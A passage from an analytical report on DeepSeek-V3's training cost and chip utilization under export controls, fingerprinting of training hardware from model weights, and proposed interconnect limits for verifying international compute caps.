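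DeepSeek seems to have calculated these hours from the cluster's steady speed. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens a day, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours. This is almost exactly the reported total, which leaves no time for crashes and restarts. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and that pre-training took less than two months, so stoppages can have added about a week at most. Other developers lose more time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, reports 21% utilization at steady speed and 18% after counting the slow warm-up after each restart.

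### A tenth of Llama's computation

V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second on each of 2,048 GPUs gives the same total over 54.2 days.

Zhao and colleagues also report a higher speed for the same run, 432 trillion operations per second. This speed includes the full grid of attention comparisons between tokens, which is how some training software counts them. The lower speed includes only the half that the model uses, because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Using the higher speed would put the run's total at 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, but the training would be the same.

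Meta used about ten times as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the total as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 26 million H100-hours at 400 trillion operations per second per chip.

V3 nevertheless did better than Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek ran on the two models before post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions across many subjects, V3 scored 64.4 and Llama 52.8. On competition mathematics problems, V3 scored 61.6 and Llama 49.0. Llama was ahead on some reading tests and very slightly better at predicting ordinary text, with 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548 (lower is better). DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming in its training data, which may explain why V3 led on those subjects but not in general text prediction.

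### Standing at release

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it compared the finished assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
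| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on every test here except factual recall. Claude beat V3 on four of the six tests, by a wide margin on the software-bug test. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and OpenAI had released newer versions of GPT-4o by then.

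DeepSeek claimed the best mathematics scores only among models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI had already released o1-preview, which did reason at length, though DeepSeek says V3 beat it on some tests, including MATH-500. V3 was therefore close to the frontier of late 2024 but probably not at it. The models in the table are now long out of date, so the scores matter only as evidence of what 2,048 export-compliant chips could produce at the time.

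### The same utilization as Meta

DeepSeek's two speeds correspond to 43.7% and 38.9% of the H800's peak in sixteen-bit arithmetic. Meta's percentages for Llama on H100s are almost identical. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 430 trillion operations per second per GPU (43% of peak) on 8,192 GPUs, 400 trillion (41%) on 16,384, and 380 trillion (38%) in a later stage with much longer documents. The speed per GPU was lower on 16,384 GPUs than on 8,192 because the total batch stayed the same, so each copy of the model processed less text per step.

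Meta had full-speed NVLink and used tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs in a node. Its network cards ran at 400 gigabits per second, like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's engineering may not have fully made up for the export rule's limits.

The main problem with this conclusion is that DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in eight bits, and the H800 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, twice its sixteen-bit peak. Against that peak, V3's utilization was only 19–22%. About a ninth of the operations, mainly the attention comparisons, stayed in sixteen bits. A fairer peak that allows for them is about 1,780 trillion, and DeepSeek's 385 trillion is still only 22% of that.

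An H100 training a dense model in eight bits can run nearly twice as fast as DeepSeek's GPUs did on V3. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmarks for its training software, lists 737 trillion operations per second per GPU for Llama 3.1 405B on 1,024 H100s, or 37% of the eight-bit peak.

Slow links are probably not the main reason for that gap, because mixture-of-experts models also run slowly on H100s with full-speed NVLink. In the same benchmarks, three dense models of very different sizes run at 719–744 trillion operations per second, while V3 runs at 338 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, also a mixture-of-experts model, at 233 trillion. The likely causes are the traffic between experts and the small matrices each expert multiplies, which give the chip less work per transfer and per memory access.

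| Training run or benchmark | Chips | Speed per GPU (trillion operations/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, counting all of the attention grid | 2,048 H800s | 432 | 44% | 22% |
| V3, counting half of it | 2,048 H800s | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta, 16-bit | 8,192 H100s | 430 | 43% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta, 16-bit | 16,384 H100s | 400 | 41% | – |
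| Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA benchmark, 8-bit | 1,024 H100s | 737 | 75% | 37% |
| V3, NVIDIA benchmark, 8-bit | 1,024 H100s | 338 | 34% | 17% |

Utilization also varies widely between developers whose chips have no export limits. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion operations per second per chip, or 56% of the sixteen-bit peak, in a roughly five-day run on 128 H100s. It estimates that an H100 can reach at most about 794 trillion on real matrix multiplications, so the run achieved 70% of the practical maximum. The 21% in *Beam Model Technical Report* is also a share of the sixteen-bit peak. V3's 39–44% lies between 21% and 56%, and so would the figure for a run that had lost a third of its speed to slow links.

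### The H100 run that nobody did

Measuring the slowdown factor directly would require engineers as good as DeepSeek's to train V3 on H100s, and nobody has published such a run. The closest comparison is NVIDIA's benchmark, in which each H100 processed 1,297 tokens per second. DeepSeek processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 per second on each H800, which is 19% more despite the H800's slower links.

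The comparison shows that software can matter more than the difference between the two chips, not that slow links help. NVIDIA used its own software and, unlike DeepSeek, split some of the work across pairs of GPUs with tensor parallelism. It also forced the tokens to spread evenly among the experts, which makes a benchmark look better than a real run.

In November 2025, NVIDIA reported 4,357 tokens per second per GPU for V3, using the same software on 256 of its GB300 chips. By August 2026, a newer edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* listed 6,288 for the same number of GB300s, a 44% gain. A 19% difference between two sets of software is therefore weak evidence about hardware, since one set can improve by 44% on unchanged chips.

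V3's timings give a rough upper limit on how much the slow links can have slowed training. If every link, both inside and between nodes, had been infinitely fast, DeepSeek could have used the 15% of cores it had reserved for moving data for arithmetic instead. That would shorten the overlapped passes from 13.95 seconds per step to about 11.8. The other passes would lose their transfers, which take roughly half their time at a 1:1 ratio of computation to communication, and would also run on all the cores, so they would shrink from 3.6 seconds to about 1.5. If the idle time vanished too, the whole step, including the parameter update, would take 13.7 seconds instead of 19.93, and k would be about 1.46.

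This ceiling is generous in some respects. Pipeline parallelism causes some idle time however fast the links are, and the H100's links also have limited speed. Its network cards run at the same speed as the H800's, and the network was what limited V3's communication, while NVLink had spare capacity. Moving DeepSeek's software to H100s unchanged would therefore have saved very little, and k would be close to 1.

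The estimate relies on DeepSeek's approximate 1:1 ratio, and the ceiling would be higher if transfers took longer than arithmetic during the overlapped passes. It also keeps the model fixed, although with H100s DeepSeek might have placed the experts differently, dropped the four-node cap or chosen another design that learned more from each operation. The estimate leaves out the effect of such changes because it is based on timing V3 alone.

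For V3 as DeepSeek designed it, k was probably between 1.0 and 1.5, and closer to 1.0 when compared with H100s. At k = 1.1, the slow links added about five days and 240,000 GPU-hours, or half a million dollars at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. At the upper limit, they added 17 days.

### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek says the price covers only the final training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without some feature to measure what the feature contributes.

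The experiments DeepSeek describes give a minimum estimate of that research. Besides the paired tests of eight-bit arithmetic, it ran similar pairs for its method of balancing the experts and for training the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. In all three cases, the larger models had about 230 billion parameters and trained on 540 billion to about 900 billion tokens each. The smaller models had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens each.

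If each comparison took two runs, the twelve runs together used about 7.4 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the computation used to train V3. At the speed of V3's training run, that is about 530,000 GPU-hours, or $1.1 million. DeepSeek may have reused some runs in more than one comparison, which would lower the figure. But the estimate leaves out the run that diverged, the trials of the logarithmic number format, the tests of models with one billion and three billion parameters, and everything DeepSeek did not report, so the real total was probably much higher.

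The price is also calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the cluster by the hour for only the 57 days or so that V3's training took. Renting 2,048 GPUs for a full year at the same rate would cost $36 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network alone would cost about $9 million to buy, more than the stated price of the whole run.

The cost estimate also leaves out salaries and data preparation. For post-training, DeepSeek assembled 1.5 million example answers. An internal model from its R1 series, which reasons at length before answering, wrote many of those on mathematics, programming and logic. An earlier model wrote others, which human annotators checked. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training would occupy the cluster for only two and a half hours, so they cannot include training the models that wrote the answers.

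The $5.576 million is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the final run, for someone who already had the design, data, software and access to a cluster. It is a poor measure of what DeepSeek spent to get there, so comparing it with an American company's total budget is misleading. For a state that wants to break a compute cap quickly, though, the cost and duration of the final run matter most, provided it can do the research beforehand.

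### How long the engineering took

DeepSeek has not published how many people worked on V3's software or for how long. But Nvidia started selling the H800 in March 2023, so DeepSeek had at most 21 months to work with the chip before it released V3.

DeepSeek did much of the groundwork before V3. It says DeepSeek-V2, one version of which is dated 6 May 2024, had already validated V3's basic architecture. V2 also limited how many GPUs each token could go to, a forerunner of V3's four-node cap. DeepSeek's engineers had written their training framework, HAI-LLM, from scratch.

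V3 appeared less than eight months after that version of V2, and its training run took about two of those months. If DeepSeek started on V3's new features only after releasing V2, it had under six months to design and test them, though it may well have started earlier. The dates therefore suggest that such work takes months for a team that already has most of the tools, and perhaps a year or more for a team without them.

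Nvidia says six months of software work made V3 train nearly ten times as fast on 256 GB300 GPUs with JAX, a widely used framework. It also reports a sixfold gain with TorchTitan. These are a vendor's claims about its own products, and gains this large imply the early versions were very slow. Still, they suggest that a well-staffed team starting from general-purpose software needs several months of software work to train a model like V3 efficiently, even when the design is public and the links between GPUs are fast.

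Time spent tuning software counts towards breakout only if the state has to spend it after deciding to break the cap. A state could do the tuning in advance on smaller models, or on a permitted number of chips. NVIDIA kept 98.5% of per-GPU speed when it went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, which suggests that results on a small cluster carry over fairly well to a larger one.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

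Zhao and colleagues attribute the size of V3's cluster, just over 2,000 GPUs, to policy constraints, but they do not say how many chips DeepSeek owned. The company's 2024 paper on Fire-Flyer, an earlier system, describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s.

Some outsiders put DeepSeek's chip total much higher. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never sell to China without a licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 that month, but across several kinds of chip: around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s, and H20s for most of the rest. The mix matters because 30,000 H20s have only about the arithmetic speed of 4,500 H800s. Nvidia later said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

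Neither estimate comes with evidence that outsiders can check, and a larger fleet would not contradict DeepSeek's account of V3, because a company that runs experiments and serves a popular chatbot needs far more chips than one training run occupies. At the speed of NVIDIA's H100 benchmark, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.2 million GPU-hours, only a fifth more than DeepSeek reported, so its figure can be explained without hidden chips. DeepSeek also designed V3's routing around an NVLink speed of 160 GB/s, an odd choice for anyone training on H100s. This evidence is indirect, but outsiders have to rely on it unless researchers learn to detect traces of the hardware in a model's published weights.

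In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had used 512 H800s to train R1, the reasoning model it built from V3 and released that January. According to the supplement, the training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which is about 12 days on 512 chips. It cost $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. As with V3, that figure excludes earlier costs, including the cost of V3 itself.

According to the supplement, DeepSeek also used A100s for preliminary experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. A100s have full-speed NVLink, so some of the research behind DeepSeek's models did not take place on slowed links. The chips were probably bought before the 2022 controls, since the Fire-Flyer cluster dates from that period.

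R1 is weaker evidence than V3 about how slow links affect training. DeepSeek trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards successful answers. Zhao and colleagues say the critical bottleneck in this kind of work is how fast the chips can generate attempts. Separate groups of chips can generate attempts at the same time while exchanging little data with each other, so a developer can spread much of the work over small clusters.

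## Other developers on limited chips, and what they turned to next

Several other Chinese developers trained models on export-compliant chips. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, trained its reasoning model M1 much as DeepSeek trained R1. It reported in June 2025 that the reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rent, or just over $2 per GPU-hour. As with R1, though, reinforcement learning is weaker evidence than pre-training of how much slow links hinder training.

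### Pre-training on the A800 and H800

Two companies published utilization figures for A800s in 2023. Baichuan, in Beijing, trained dense models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1,024 A800s and reported more than 180 trillion operations per second per chip, or 58% of peak. Skywork, a team at the internet company Kunlun, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 A800s and reported 56.5% of peak. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns* found almost the same utilization, 59.67%, for unrestricted A100s, though with a different model.

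These runs are weak evidence about the H800 because its links are slower relative to its computing speed. The models were also small enough that a copy fit on a few GPUs, so the developers had less need to split layers across a node.

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, is a closer match for DeepSeek. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than V3. In a public question-and-answer session that November, Moonshot's staff said the company used H800s with InfiniBand and had fewer GPUs than its American rivals, but did not say how many. At V3's speed, training K2 on 2,048 H800s would have taken six or seven weeks.

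K2 copies most of V3's architecture but drops the expert grouping that V3 uses to limit each token to experts on at most four nodes, so a token can go to experts on any node. If tokens' preferred experts are spread randomly across nodes, this raises traffic between nodes by a third or more. Moonshot evidently found the extra traffic acceptable, which suggests that H800 owners could manage without the cap.

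| Model | Stage | Chips | Duration | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) | Pre-training | 1,024 A800s | – | 58% |
| Skywork-13B | Pre-training | 512 A800s | 39 days | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pre-training | 2,048 H800s | 54 days | 39–44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | about 12 days | – |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | three weeks | – |

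A developer whose H800 run went badly has little reason to describe it publicly. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026, found that few developers disclose their training hardware. Many Chinese developers shared DeepSeek's interest in efficiency, however. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a wide range of them prioritising models that need little computation.

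### Fire-Flyer's ordinary PCIe links

DeepSeek had worked with slow links before the export rules existed. Its Fire-Flyer 2 cluster used 10,000 A100s that plugged into standard PCIe slots. Each slot carries about 32 GB/s each way, compared with 300 GB/s over the A100's NVLink, so a chip could do nearly 10,000 operations in the time it took to send one byte, twice as many as the H800.

DeepSeek chose this design to save money. Its 2024 paper on the cluster reports performance close to that of Nvidia's own A100 servers at half the cost and with 40% less energy. DeepSeek wrote software that added up gradients in the servers' main memory. It also overlapped communication with computation, as it later did for V3. These methods worked well for data parallelism, but when DeepSeek moved on to large language models, it added NVLink bridges between pairs of GPUs, which suggests that PCIe alone was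 no longer enough.

### Clusters of desktop cards

In late 2026 Chinese companies began testing a chip with no NVLink. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* describes companies, including ByteDance, linking large numbers of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional desktops. Early tests found that such clusters can pre-train small models. The account relies on a single report by the technology outlet The Information, and the newspaper's summary gives no model size, chip count or training speed.

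*NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists a PCIe 5.0 slot, which carries 64 GB/s each way, as the card's only connection to other chips. The card's memory bandwidth is 1,398 GB/s, just below the 1,400 GB/s that Reuters reported in 2025 as a limit in the licence requirement that stopped H20 sales.

The table compares the card with an H800, on the assumption that Nvidia kept the card's performance score below 4,800. That would limit the card to about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

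| | H800 | RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computation (trillion 16-bit operations/s) | 989 | up to 300 (assumed) |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 84 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 1,398 |
| Fastest link to other GPUs, one direction (GB/s) | 200 | 64 |
| Operations while one byte moves over that link | 4,900 | up to 4,700 |

On this assumption, the card's link is about as fast relative to its arithmetic speed as the H800's. But an H800 has a separate path to its network card, while all traffic to and from an RTX Pro 5500 shares one slot. In V3's design, a GPU forwards each token that arrives from another node to an average of two experts within its own node. Because that forwarding would use the same slot, only about a third of the 64 GB/s, or 21 GB/s, would be left for traffic between nodes.

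Even 21 GB/s per card might be enough. V3 does roughly 24,000 operations for each byte it sends between nodes, so the transfers would not delay computation as long as each card did no more than about 500 trillion operations per second. The card's assumed peak is 300 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and 600 trillion in 8-bit, and real runs stay well below the peak. This rough calculation assumes a fast network adapter for every card and software as good as DeepSeek's, but it suggests that slow links alone would not prevent such a cluster from training a model like V3.

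However, matching the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 6,750 cards, which would cost about $77 million at the price of $11,400 each given in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. More cards also mean more failures and more pieces of the model to coordinate.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily, memory speed and capacity are a further constraint, and Chinese companies have asked server makers to improve the card's performance. The card has 84 GB of memory, slightly more than an H800, and its memory is also slightly faster relative to its assumed arithmetic speed. The companies may therefore be more concerned with running finished models, where memory bandwidth often limits the speed. Buyers want the card mainly to run finished models, according to three people familiar with the orders cited by The Indian Express.

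The Indian Express put Chinese orders at more than 6 million cards in October 2026, and Korea JoongAng Daily later reported more than 10 million. Nvidia cannot fill these orders. One source told Reuters, which reported the story that the Indian Express ran, that partners might receive only 5–10% of what they had asked for. Nvidia has also paused development of a server rack for 256 of the cards while it waits for guidance from the American and Chinese governments. Beijing might not let companies buy the cards in bulk.

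### Reading the hardware from a model's weights

Several Chinese developers appear to have used better chips when they could get them. On 12 November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models released since April: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Nvidia needs a licence to sell Blackwell data-centre chips to China, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that nobody has reported one for these companies.

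The method relies on how software sets a model's starting parameters, or weights. Before training, it fills them with random-looking numbers that depend entirely on a starting value, the seed. PyTorch, the framework most developers use, divides this work among the GPU's cores, so the number of cores determines where each number lands. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example from the study. When 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81.

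Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few nearly unchanged, such as the weights for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and core count for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, then checked the matches on weights he had left out of the search. The core count identifies the chip's family. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 cores for Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H800. The Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

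The clearest result is for DeepSeek. DePue ran the same software on a physical B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. An H100 did not reproduce them, but it reproduced the surviving numbers in DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 did not. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 matched all 13 rows he tested.

AMD's MI300X can produce the same pattern if its owner switches off about half of its cores. Small differences in arithmetic between the two makers' chips ruled this out for V4-Flash. DePue considers it unlikely for the other five models because a developer would have no obvious reason to switch off the cores.

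DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched their disclosures every time. This is strong evidence that the method identifies the chip family correctly, but weaker evidence that the chip that created the weights also trained the model, because developers who disclose a single type of chip probably used it for both.

As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but he didn't name them.

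### What the fingerprints leave open

The method identifies the hardware that created the starting weights. Creating them takes a tiny fraction of the time that training does, and a developer could do it on one cluster and train on another. According to the study, as quoted in The Vanguard, the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips did the training. The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that they could have been in data centres outside China, where many Chinese firms rent computing power.

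Later models can also inherit a fingerprint from earlier ones. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by further training K3, so the six models come from only five pre-training runs. According to Mahadik (2026), most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are Hopper-era, and a small part matches Blackwell.

The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or an H200, because all three have 132 cores and link speed doesn't affect the starting weights. The match between V3 and an H100 therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it says, or on smuggled H100s.

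The estimates of chip numbers are much less certain than the fingerprints. Barik of The Indian Express reports that Unemployment Labs put the five runs at about 12,000 Blackwell GPUs in total, with a range of 7,000–22,000. The Russian-language account *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) gives 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro.

DePue calculated these numbers from each model's size and assumptions about the amount of training data, training time and utilization. For V4-Flash, he assumed six to eight weeks at 35% utilization and got 1,000–1,500 GPUs, but his wider range is 250 to 4,500. The Vanguard says the researchers are not confident in the estimates.

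Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers had access to Blackwell chips. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They infer this partly from mismatched trade statistics, which also include ordinary servers, so the figure is uncertain.

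### Why firms moved to Blackwell

This shift may mean that slow links were an inconvenience good engineers could work around, and that firms wanted Blackwell chips for other reasons. Or the links may have hampered training enough to make firms pay heavily for better chips, and sometimes accept legal risk. The hardware evidence alone doesn't show which is right, because a Blackwell chip is better than an H800 in every respect that matters for training.

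| | H800 | H100 | GB200 (per GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak computation (trillion 16-bit operations/s) | 989 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 186 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| NVLink, one direction (GB/s) | 200 | 450 | 900 |
| Operations while one byte moves over NVLink | 4,900 | 2,200 | 2,800 |

Arithmetic speed probably explains more of the choice than links do. A GB200 calculates 2.5 times as fast as an H800, while V3's timings suggest that even infinitely fast links would have sped up that run by at most about 1.5 times, and an H100's links by much less. The two gains depend on each other, though. A chip with the GB200's arithmetic and the H800's links would do 12,500 operations for each byte it sent, which would make it much harder to hide the transfers behind computation.

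According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 attributed part of the model's gap with the leading American models to a shortage of pre-training compute, and the company planned to close it by "scaling up the pre-training compute". Faster links would help only to the extent that they raise chip utilization.

The rush for the RTX Pro 5500 is further evidence that firms will buy chips without fast links when they cannot get enough computing power any other way. But most of those buyers want to run models, which requires less data to move between chips than pre-training does.

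Chinese chip makers can choose their own link speeds, and they have invested heavily in fast links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips over links that carry 392 GB/s each way per chip, nearly twice the H800's speed. Each chip can do about 1,900 operations in the time it takes to send a byte, fewer than an H100. Huawei's choice suggests that designers consider fast links worth the expense, though Huawei needs them partly because its chips are slower than Nvidia's and a large model has to be spread over more of them.

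Some developers have already moved to Chinese hardware. Mahadik reports that Meituan, a delivery company, trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of specialized AI chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek is reportedly working with Huawei to pre-train its next model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Supply remains a problem because Chinese manufacturers struggle to get advanced production equipment. Renting abroad is becoming harder too. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large-scale computing power to Chinese companies.

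The evidence suggests that slow links were an inconvenience for skilled teams, and that a shortage of total computing power mattered more. The H200 would allow a cleaner test, because it differs from the H800 mainly in its links and memory. Mahadik reports that the models Unemployment Labs examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all carry Hopper fingerprints. Some developers may have used H200s and others H800s left over from 2023, but both chips leave the same fingerprint.

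## The much tighter interconnect limits proposed for international agreements

Proposals for enforcing a compute cap would restrict the network between servers, which the 2022 export rule did not limit. They would let a small group of chips keep fast links to one another but slow the group's connection to everything outside it to about the speed of early home broadband.

### Fixed sets, pods and switches

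Gabriel Kulp of RAND, an American research organization, and his colleagues introduced the "fixed set" in 2024. The chipmaker assembles a set number of chips into a pod and authorizes each chip in advance to communicate at high speed only with the others in that pod. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that tamper-resistant hardware would check the connections, and the chips would stop working if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip.

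O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible design with no permanent pods. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and exchange data with only a limited number of other chips, and a regulator could raise or lower that number. Both designs would need new hardware features. An H100, for example, can encrypt what it sends over PCIe but probably not what it sends over NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a pod should be, how much outside bandwidth it should have and how an owner would replace a broken chip in a permanent pod.

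Scher and Thiergart propose putting the limit in the network equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. Each pod of perhaps 128 chips would connect to the outside through a switch with two settings, 400 gigabits per second or 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s). Inspectors and security cameras could check the setting without seeing any code, data or model weights. At the low setting, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so the pod would need to switch briefly to the high setting, for instance once every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years.

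Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates limits on outside equipment as achievable in the near term and limits built into chips as speculative. He also mentions a much looser idea, restricting communication outside an authorized pod to less than 1 GB/s, which arose from a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment. If that limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 128 could send 128 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B in pods of that size needs about 131 GB/s between pods, so the per-chip limit would at worst roughly double the training time.

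Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) made the most recent proposal in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They suggest a limit of 1–10 megabits per second (0.125–1.25 MB/s) between nodes and built a prototype to test it. Scher supervised the project, so it does not independently confirm his earlier proposal.

### Why training sends so much more data

When a model answers users, its chips receive questions and send back answers as tokens. Each token is identified by a number that takes up about two bytes. A group of chips that holds a full copy of the model can answer questions without contacting any other group, however many copies the developer runs.

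Training needs much more bandwidth than inference because copies of the model have to exchange gradients, which are as large as the model itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs about 100,000 times as much for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes (TB, a thousand GB). A node that sends and receives that much in every ten-second step needs about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹. For inference, they assume a node of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s, or roughly 10⁶ bytes per second.

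V3's training run suggests the training estimate is about right. DeepSeek's cluster processed about 3.2 million tokens per second and sent about 172 KB between nodes per token in each of the 58 mixture-of-experts layers. That comes to about 120 GB/s in each direction for each of its 256 nodes. The agreement is partly luck, because most of V3's traffic went to and from experts, while the estimate counts only gradients. DeepSeek's eight-GPU nodes were also too small to hold a full copy of the model.

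Scher and Thiergart calculated an even larger difference for Llama 3.1 405B. Each pod of 128 H100s would send 131 GB/s of gradients during training but receive only 85 KB/s of tokens when reading users' questions, a ratio of about 1.5 million. Writing answers is slower and would need about 17 KB/s.

Per GPU, the 2026 inference estimate is about 30 times the 2024 one. Each GPU handles many more tokens per second, and so sends more data, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, against Llama's 405 billion, and because chips and software have improved. At the 2026 rate, a 72-GPU node would need about 11 times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart would allow a whole pod, and slightly more than the top of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own range. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their estimates imprecise, and 10,000 tokens per second is towards the high end, but a limit low enough to block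 training may also slow a busy inference node.

Scher and Thiergart suggest smaller pods for operators who need faster inference. They also expect that software could compress tokens to less than one bit each, down from the 17 bits they assume. That would cut the 85 KB/s to under 5 KB/s, so an agreement could set a lower limit without slowing inference.

Generating images takes more bandwidth than generating text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, generating one image every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 KB/s. Their cluster had four GPUs, so a 72-GPU node with the same traffic per GPU would send more than 12 MB/s, about ten times the highest limit they propose. They recommend adjusting the limit to each cluster's workload. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could be restricted to text, while inspectors could more closely watch the pods that generate images.

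Pipeline parallelism sends much less data than a gradient exchange, so Scher and Thiergart consider it separately. They imagine spreading a model over 128 pods, with each layer representing a token as 5,000 numbers. At two bytes per number and 125 KB/s, only 12.5 tokens could pass between pods each second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise that to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

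### The prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their limit on two rented nodes, each with two A100s. A small program on each node counted the bytes and packets the node sent and received, and a separate server raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold.

To represent training, they ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a small mixture-of-experts model across both nodes. For inference, they used a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator.

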